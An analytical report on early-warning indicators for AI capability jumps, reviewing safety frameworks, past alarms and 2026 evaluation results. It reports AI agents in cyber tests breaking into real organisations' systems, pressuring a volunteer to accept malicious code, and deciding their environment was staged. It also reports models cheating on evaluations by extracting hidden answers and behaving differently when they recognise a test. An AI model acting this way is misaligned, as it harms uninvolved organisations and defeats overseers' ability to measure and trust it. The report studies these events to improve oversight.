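An indicator must be much more likely to appear when a dangerous jump has happened than when it hasn't, which means a likelihood ratio well above 1. A rise from 2% to 20% in the share of runs in which a new model hides an error from its operator, measured on the same tasks, is a better indicator than a report that a model deceived a user, which doesn't meet this standard, because a change of that size is less likely if nothing important has changed. For the same reason, Google DeepMind's scores on its harder cyber test are now more informative than its cyber alert.

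A warning sign also has to appear early enough for people to respond. Measurable harm, one of IST's criteria for Level 4, is good at distinguishing real danger from false alarms but comes too late. So does one of Google DeepMind's levels for AI research, which a model reaches once the company has used the model to speed up AI development well beyond historical rates. Any warning has to come from the alert threshold below that level. The earliest signs are usually the most ambiguous, so no single indicator is likely to be both early and decisive.

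Someone independent of the developer should be able to observe an indicator. Military criteria for indicators, such as those Proctor collected, pay little attention to this because armies don't rely on the enemy to report its own forces. Warnings about AI, however, can depend on developers' own measurements. Google DeepMind judges its levels for AI research partly by its own rate of progress, which outsiders can't see. IST's list relies on public reports, which depend on who looks and who is willing to publish. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and a company that reviewed none would have had no such incidents to report. Comparing developers by their number of reported incidents could therefore make the most candid one look the most dangerous.

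A useful indicator should be hard for developers or models to game. A developer can train on material that resembles the test, or move the threshold. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research found causal evidence that awareness of being evaluated reduced models' covert behaviour. A new model that misbehaves less in tests may therefore be safer, or just better at recognising them. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping some tasks secret and comparing test results with records of ordinary use.

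Finally, someone should decide in advance what to do when the indicator appears. Google DeepMind does this fairly well, since it must assess the model and draw up a plan after an alert, though it has wide discretion over what the plan contains. IST hopes its levels will help policymakers see when to pause and intervene. But with the August rating, IST asked them only to pay attention, ask questions and seek clarity, which they could have done without a scale.

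### What outsiders can check

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from things at least one competitor already does.

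Scores on individual criteria matter more for warning than the totals. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside their predefined categories, so an unlisted threat could arise without triggering an alert. Seven of the twelve did not commit to internal audits. Several measured their own risk against that of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without anyone breaking a rule.

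These scores are based on written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice. One of the assessors was also the lead author of the scoring scheme. The assessors concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Google DeepMind has since added its tracked levels and a section on governance. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement overall but finds the governance section thin and external accountability limited.

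Governments now have more access to developers' frameworks. Under California's SB-53, large developers must publish their frameworks, including how they handle models used only inside the company, and face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, developers that sign the code of practice under the AI Act must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Officials can therefore see what a company has promised, but the frameworks don't contain test results.

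Officials mostly depend on companies to share results voluntarily. Google DeepMind publishes its alerts when it releases a model. After an alert, it aims to inform governments directly only if the model has reached a critical level and poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety.

The UK's AI Security Institute is in a stronger position because it can run its own tests, including with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. American officials had less information about the OpenAI incident. After it happened, a congressional subcommittee asked the company for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records.

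Unreleased models are the hardest to monitor. Google DeepMind requires its full assessment before a model's first external release, and a model used only by the company's staff may never appear in a published report. One of the OpenAI models in the summer's incidents had not been released, so a government relying on published test results would have had no warning about it.

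## What happened after earlier alarms about AI capabilities?

Public alarms about AI models go back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and declined to release the full version. Later alarms concerned biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. To judge an alarm fairly, one has to know what the people who raised it claimed, which is often less than others remember.

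### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt for a page or more in coherent English, though it usually took a few tries to get a good sample, and some samples described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse and spam. The company released only a version about a twelfth of the size, called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of press coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", a phrase that leaves out OpenAI's doubts.

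OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that OpenAI staff meanwhile monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. The staff saw people with little technical understanding discuss misusing GPT-2, though there was less of this discussion by mid-May. They found no sign that anyone was building a tool for spam or phishing. Skilled criminals and governments are harder to observe, so OpenAI couldn't rule out that they were misusing the model.

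According to OpenAI, researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. So the model could do some of what OpenAI feared, but nobody saw a flood of fake news and spam.

The nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model probably didn't prevent serious misuse. Students built a similar model and published it. By August anyone could download a version half the size of the full model, and people surveyed by Cornell University found its text almost as credible (6.72 out of 10, against 6.91 for the full model). If the full model would have caused serious misuse, the August version should have caused some too. The alarm was false as a warning about GPT-2 itself, unless criminals or governments misused the model without anyone noticing.

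Withholding the model may still have been reasonable, because doing so had few downsides and OpenAI could reverse the decision at any time. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) makes a case for releasing the model but leaves open whether OpenAI should have done so. In August 2019 OpenAI also warned that the problems of large models would grow. This second warning was about later models, so GPT-2's harmless record can't refute it.

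### The letter calling for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories said that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and that companies were racing to build systems nobody could reliably control. They asked every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. By early May, 27,565 people had signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

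Six months later the Future of Life Institute conceded that "a pause never materialized" and that competition between the companies had, if anything, intensified. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), the organisers had failed to get a pause but had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI.

Companies have since trained far more powerful models, and no catastrophe has followed. Nobody paused, so a pause didn't prevent one. But the warning wasn't clearly false, because the letter doesn't predict a catastrophe within six months or by any other date. It raises its gravest fears as questions, such as whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Its main argument is that nobody should build powerful AI until they are confident that the effects will be positive. Three years without a catastrophe don't disprove that argument, though someone could still reject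 it as too cautious.

The letter's weakness as a warning is that it gives no date and no observation that would count against it. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute allowed that it might be wrong to expect human-level AI sooner than many people did, but it didn't explain what evidence would show that it was wrong. The warning is unresolved, and it is hard to see what could resolve it short of a disaster.

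### Biological weapons

Researchers have tested the biological warnings more directly by measuring how much AI helps people. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. Participants answered questions about five stages of making a biological weapon, and graders scored the written answers without knowing who had used the model.

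GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for the experts and by 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experts' larger gain may have had little to do with expertise, because OpenAI gave them a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most mild help, but warned that future systems could give malicious people sizable benefits. It hoped such tests could serve as a "tripwire". But with 100 participants, the experiment could detect only very large effects, so the lack of a significant result was weak reassurance. The experiment also tested only written answers, not laboratory work.

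Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the practical side. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and had to work out how to do them. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

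Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. These results show no sign of a benefit, but nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

Other results suggest that AI gave some help. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. Pooling the results across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because they chose the analysis only after the trial, in response to how few people had completed the tasks. The models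 often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

By contrast, Scale Labs and its partners found that non-experts with AI did better than trained experts on several computer-based biology tests. Someone who saw only those results would probably have expected a much larger effect in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

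*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, counts AI as providing "real uplift" only if it raises an untrained person's skills enough for them to perform a complex technical task competently. Few people in the later trial reached that level in the core sequence, with or without AI. But five novices completed the sequence using only the internet, so some danger already existed without AI, and AI might add to it.

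Anyone who warned that the models of mid-2025 would let most novices produce a virus was wrong. OpenAI's warning, which concerned future models, is also unresolved. Companies have released more capable models since the trial, and Google DeepMind's biological alert went off again for one of them in August 2026. Neither experiment tested whether AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory, where they would start much closer to success than a novice. The absence of an AI-assisted attack is also weak evidence against the warning, because biological attacks were rare before AI and developers now put safeguards on their models.

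### DeepSeek R1

The alarm over R1 in January 2025 came only after DeepSeek had released the model, so for policymakers R1 was a miss. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that R1 overturned the assumption that China could not produce advanced, globally competitive AI at scale. They put it in the same category as Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. Americans knew a satellite was possible but hadn't expected a country they considered backward to launch the first one.

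R1 showed that a Chinese company could build a competitive model, but not that China would overtake the United States or that American controls on chip exports were useless. Those conclusions were new predictions, which need their own evidence.

### Mythos Preview and the incidents of summer 2026

In April 2026 people began to warn publicly about the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The warning was about what the model could do, so a lack of attacks would not refute it. The incidents that came to light in July and August involved other models, including Claude Mythos 5. They make the general fear about such models more credible, but it is still unclear what an attacker could have done with Mythos Preview.

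On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later Hugging Face and OpenAI attributed the intrusion to two OpenAI models that had been taking a cyber test, one of them unreleased. The Institute for Security and Technology, which compared the companies' disclosures, reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days and reached a live database. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

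Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and found six runs in which Claude models had got into the live systems of three organisations. The earliest run dated from April, the same month as the public warnings about Mythos Preview. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access. In one case, software published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, and then concluded that the environment was staged.

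Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Developers run a great many tests, and at that rate a million runs would produce about 43 such cases.

On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned actions on the real internet. A Mythos 5 agent took nearly all of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code, and the volunteer refused. The institute found no evidence of harm. It described the case as the first in which risks from autonomy and deception had appeared clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

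Some people had anticipated part of this. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises about a loss of control at an AI lab, which showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. During the real incidents, nobody was watching the agents live. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute had pointed to a test in which GPT-4, prompted by its testers, tricked a worker into solving a CAPTCHA, and by 2026 an agent was deceiving people without such a prompt.

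OpenAI had a more specific sign. Earlier models had encountered the same weakness in its test environment but stopped without getting past the barrier. A more capable or more persistent model was likely to try again. Such failed attempts are useful warnings because they can appear while there is still time to repair the barrier.

The Institute for Security and Technology titled its analysis *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The institute was judging its own prediction, and a general warning that agents will exceed their limits could fit many different events. Still, the narrow claim was correct, since AI agents did exceed their limits and act on real systems. There was no loss of control as the institute defines it.

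All the incidents also began in tests, with some safeguards switched off and a route to the internet open, and the agents seem to have been trying to complete their assigned tasks. This makes the incidents weaker evidence about models in ordinary use, but they were not harmless, because the agents broke into organisations that had not agreed to take part.

### Do AI safety advocates cry wolf?

Critics of AI safety advocates have a serious case. For seven years, advocates and companies have raised alarms about powerful models, yet companies have released such models without catastrophe. Because few warnings include a date, the people who issue them rarely have to admit a mistake. AI companies can also profit from fear, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is impressive, which may attract investors, customers and job applicants. In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI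 ended the section on why it was withholding the model by noting that it was hiring. If these incentives shape the warnings, the public has good reason to discount the next one.

A company's financial interest is a partly valid reason to doubt its warnings. If it would call its model dangerous whether or not that was true, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence of danger. But companies also have an interest in sounding safe, because they want permission to sell their models. In 2024, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave at most mild help with biological weapons. Some of the evidence also comes from organizations with no model to promote as dangerous. Hugging Face was the victim of the July intrusion and disclosed it before anyone had publicly named OpenAI, and the AI Security Institute is part of the British government. A commercial motive is a good reason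 to ask for independent tests, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

Advocates reply that many of the warnings concerned future systems, so evidence about the models of the time cannot refute them. This is a good defence of the biological warnings, since OpenAI reported a weak effect in its existing model and warned about later ones. It is less convincing for the pause letter. The letter was about more powerful systems, but it called on labs to stop "immediately", and a reader could reasonably infer that the danger was close. The defence mostly fails for GPT-2, because OpenAI withheld that model out of concern about how people would use it.

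The defence also loses credibility if advocates use it every time. Someone who always says the next model will be the dangerous one can never be proved wrong, and listeners will eventually notice. Advocates could avoid this by attaching a date to each warning.

The critics are right about GPT-2 and right that many warnings are too vague to score. But they are wrong to count every quiet year as a refutation, even of warnings that had no deadline. Since July 2026, they also can't claim that nothing the advocates warned about has happened, though what happened was far smaller than the catastrophes that advocates worry about most.

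Small incidents are hard to warn about. *Should we cry "wolf"?*, a short forum post, imagines shepherds who spot a wolf the size of a chihuahua. If they keep quiet, everyone may get used to ignoring wolves as they grow. If they shout "wolf", the villagers will expect a large one, feel deceived and perhaps stay at home next time. A reply to the post suggests explaining each situation in detail and how it bears on the larger risk. In August the Institute for Security and Technology complained that most commentary on the incidents had been either very alarmist or far too dismissive. It would be accurate to say that AI agents broke into several organisations' systems during badly contained tests, and that the known damage was limited.

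### How the choice of cases changes the score

| Date | Alarm | Verdict in October 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 could flood the internet with fake news and spam | False for GPT-2 itself | Nobody saw it happen, even after a nearly equal version came out |
| March 2023 | Training models beyond GPT-4 could end in disaster | Unresolved | The letter had no deadline, and no lab paused |
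| January 2024 | Future models could help people make biological weapons | Unresolved | The only large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 |
| January 2025 | R1 showed that China could build competitive AI | A miss | The alarm came after the event |
| 2025 to early 2026 | AI agents could exceed their limits before monitors reacted | Borne out on a small scale | Agents reached real organisations' systems |
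| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview could enable serious cyberattacks | Unresolved | The later incidents involved other models |

The table has five warnings, excluding R1, which arrived without an effective warning. One was borne out, one was false and three are unresolved. A critic who calls every warning false unless the danger has visibly arrived would count four false alarms out of five. Someone who counts only settled cases would find one success and one failure. A supporter who counts the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute as three separate successes would claim three out of four.

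The score also depends on which cases are counted and when. If the critic also counts Google DeepMind's five known cyber alerts as warnings, nine out of ten warnings were false alarms. In June 2026, the same list would have contained no warning that was borne out.

Averted events will also be scarce in any collection of famous warnings, because if a developer finds a dangerous ability and quietly removes it before release, there is no public alarm to record. Misses are easy to leave out too, because a search for alarms won't find an event that nobody warned about. The opposite error is to start from an incident and look back for someone who predicted it, since with enough people issuing warnings, there will nearly always be one who did.

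A fairer count would set the rule for including cases before anyone knows how they turn out. For example, it could include every formal alert that a named group of developers issues from a given date, and every serious incident involving their models, whether or not anyone had warned of it.

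## How can evaluators tell a sudden capability gain from a measurement artefact?

Before evaluators can judge an alarm about a sudden gain in an AI model's abilities, they have to establish that the gain happened. A test score may jump because the new model is much better than the last one, or because the testers changed the scoring rule, gave the model better tools or didn't notice that it had cheated. A jump is an artefact if it comes from the way testers measured and would disappear if they measured differently.

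### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small language models did no better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. If dangerous abilities appeared in the same way, an alert threshold would give no advance warning, because scores would stay flat until models already had those abilities.

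Schaeffer and colleagues replied a year later in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They found that most of the reported leaps came from tests with all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit for the same answers, scores rose smoothly as models grew, revealing steady improvement that the original scoring had hidden.

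Suppose a task takes ten steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task about 11% of the time, because 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11. At 90% per step, it will complete the task about 35% of the time, and at 99%, about 90% of the time. Evaluators who graph only completed tasks will see a nearly useless model become a reliable one, even though its per-step success rate rose modestly.

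The two papers' positions were closer than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had conceded that strict scoring could make gradual improvement look sudden, and Schaeffer and colleagues didn't rule out that some abilities could appear suddenly.

Evaluators now plot scores against release dates more often than against model size, but the choice of scale still matters. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that moves through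 the easier range will seem to have leapt when it has improved only a little. The leading models of 2026 are well past that range, so this effect can't explain their results.

### When harm depends on the whole chain

A jump in completed tasks can matter a great deal even if performance on every step improved gradually. A burglar who must open ten locks to reach a safe steals nothing from it if he opens only nine. If causing harm requires completing every step, the all-or-nothing score is the better guide to harm, and the per-step score is useful because evaluators can use it to spot progress earlier.

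The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test that gives both kinds of score. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The attacker has to steal credentials, move between machines and finally extract data from a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones, which evaluators can use to score partial progress.

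AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The average number of steps rose by 38%, while the share of attempts that finished the attack rose from zero to 30%. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, averages of 16 and 22 steps would correspond to success rates of about 95% and 98% per step. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these rates are rough, but they show that a small improvement at each step may be enough for a model to start finishing attacks.

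Evaluators who counted only completed attacks would have recorded zeros until Mythos Preview. Those who also tracked the average number of steps completed could see that Opus 4.6 was getting halfway, which was a reason to expect a later model to finish.

AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, since two equally able models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that notable jumps can happen without a new release. A developer that tests a model only once, before launch, could miss one.

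Finishing the exercise is limited evidence that the model could carry out a real attack, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the exercise didn't penalise actions that would set off a security alert. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

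In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

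| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None stated |

The usual rule of counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model's software skill, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success probably overestimates that skill, since copying the answer to a week-long task is easier than doing the work. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and could also bias the estimate upwards if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck.

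METR considered none of the three figures robust. The long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared still led it to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Neither reason is very strong, because a trend can't rule out a sudden break and the scores came from the developer.

Outside evidence supports METR's conclusion, however. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Sol scores 161.1, slightly less than the 162.5 of Claude Fable 5, released a month earlier. The index also suggests that 11.3 hours is too low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this figure would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6. On the index, however, Sol is six points ahead of Opus 4.6, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. Most plausibly,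 Sol was ahead of Opus 4.6 and about level with the other leading models.

The cheating itself is informative, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment takes some of the same skills as breaking into a real system. An evaluator who records only "failed" loses that information. METR notes, however, that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of Sol.

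### Claude Mythos Preview and the limits of the test

Mythos Preview posed a different problem for METR, which had too few tasks that were hard enough. In January, METR (2026) had more than doubled its number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer, but these were still only 31 of its 228 tasks. The Decoder reports that when METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March, it estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now carries a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

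Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview was announced, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. If horizons double every four months, the next leading model should have reached about 17 hours, so the estimate of 16 hours for Mythos Preview is on trend. But the bottom of the estimate's uncertainty interval would mean no gain over Opus 4.6, and the top would mean almost nine months of progress in two. The measurement therefore can't establish whether capability jumped.

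The best evidence against a jump in general software skill is a prediction made before METR published its result. On 7 April, Donahue (2026) predicted in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* that Mythos Preview would have a time horizon of 16 hours, based on the relation between overall test scores and time horizons in 14 earlier models. The match with METR's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's figure is a lower bound and a true value of 40 hours would also fit it.

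METR's estimate caused alarm online. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that Mythos Preview still had plenty of room to improve at an 80% or 95% success threshold. He added that much of the recent progress probably came from tools such as code interpreters, and that Mythos Preview was not far off trend on the ECI.

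He is right that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do whatever a person can do in 16 hours, and METR says the same. His point about reliability is only partly right. When METR looked at tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the model always solved about a third of them and never solved another third, so the 50% success rate partly reflects which tasks the model can do, not just random failure. The reliability objection is even weaker in cybersecurity, where Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, though six self-contained exercises are a small sample.

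Even if tools explain much of the progress, a warning is no less urgent, because an attacker can use the same tools. The role of tools does matter for theories of how AI will develop.

### GPT-6 Astra and the test harness

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what the model remembers from one move to the next. This mattered a great deal in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal.

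*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The higher score came from a "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. That harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history of a long game so that the model doesn't lose the beginning. The higher score also cost less to obtain ($19,000 against $26,000).

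News reports, including TNW's, widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like figures are 7.8% and 62.7%, still an eightfold rise in about two months, so most of the headline gain remains after the correction.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol had to work out each game afresh after every move because the official harness discarded its reasoning. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed that the same features had a large effect.

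The 99.9% score may be even weaker evidence about Astra in particular. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims to have reached 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, an older model that scores 30% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is true, a good enough harness could bring an earlier model close to a perfect score, and such a score would not distinguish Astra from its predecessors.

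ARC Prize judged that Astra was "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, but didn't claim that it has human-level general intelligence. The Standard scores are consistent with a step change. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so a leap in solving them doesn't show an equal leap in messier work.

The right score depends on what evaluators want to know. To find out whether Astra is a jump over Sol, they need to test both with the same harness, so the relevant figure is 62.7%. To find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, they need its best honest performance, because people who misuse a model will choose the set-up that works best. An evaluator could therefore be right to raise an alarm over the 99.9%, even though it doesn't prove a sudden leap.

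### Has the trend broken?

People who measure different trends can disagree about whether a capability jump has happened. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 14 points a year, the leading score should have reached about 162 by June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The 90% interval for that score runs from 159 to 166, which covers more than five months of progress at that rate, so a single model would have to be several months ahead of the trend to stand out.

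In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either rate predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether these results are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

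AISI's measurement also has weaknesses. The longest time horizons depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), because without the limit models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. But the earlier trend doesn't depend on any one model, since the 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

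Both trends can be accurate, because a broad index averages many skills and may barely move when one of them improves suddenly. AISI's result is more relevant to someone protecting a hospital network, while the ECI is better evidence about whether AI progress in general has sped up. A warning that specifies which ability has improved avoids confusing the two.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests the gain in cyber skill was real. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had been using the model to look for such flaws. Some of the rise may be due to more people searching harder, but a fault in AISI's tasks could not have caused it.

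Whether a trend shows a break can depend on the choice of metrics. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four metrics and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the metrics, including the ECI and METR's time horizons, at about the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth metric, from a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Developers may not have trained models for those conditions, but Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Several curves fitted the other three metrics almost equally well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine how fast progress is now.

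Whether a jump looks real can also depend on which models evaluators include. From August to October 2026, METR worked inside Anthropic with access to results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest that Mythos Preview was a single jump, after which the old pace resumed, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which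 would exaggerate the acceleration.

Sceptics have better evidence on other kinds of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

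Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include longer and more open-ended ones. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

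The fast gains seem to be concentrated in tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train models on these by rewarding correct answers. This makes the gains less worrying for unaided AI research, which requires judgement about what is worth studying, than for cyberattacks, where it is easy to check whether an exploit works.

### A procedure for checking an apparent jump

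An evaluator who sees a surprising score can work through six steps, most of which take days. METR says its evaluations usually take at least one or two weeks, including repeated runs and checks for cheating.

1. Fix the forecast. Before testing, write down what the earlier trend predicts for the new model, with an interval, and how far above it a score must be to count as a jump. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be on trend with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, but its interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes, so a doubling could have passed unnoticed.
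2. Rerun the test under the same conditions. Keep the tasks, the harness and the token limit fixed, and test the previous model again alongside the new one. METR's time horizons for the same models moved when it enlarged its set of tasks, partly because of the new tasks and partly through random variation between runs.
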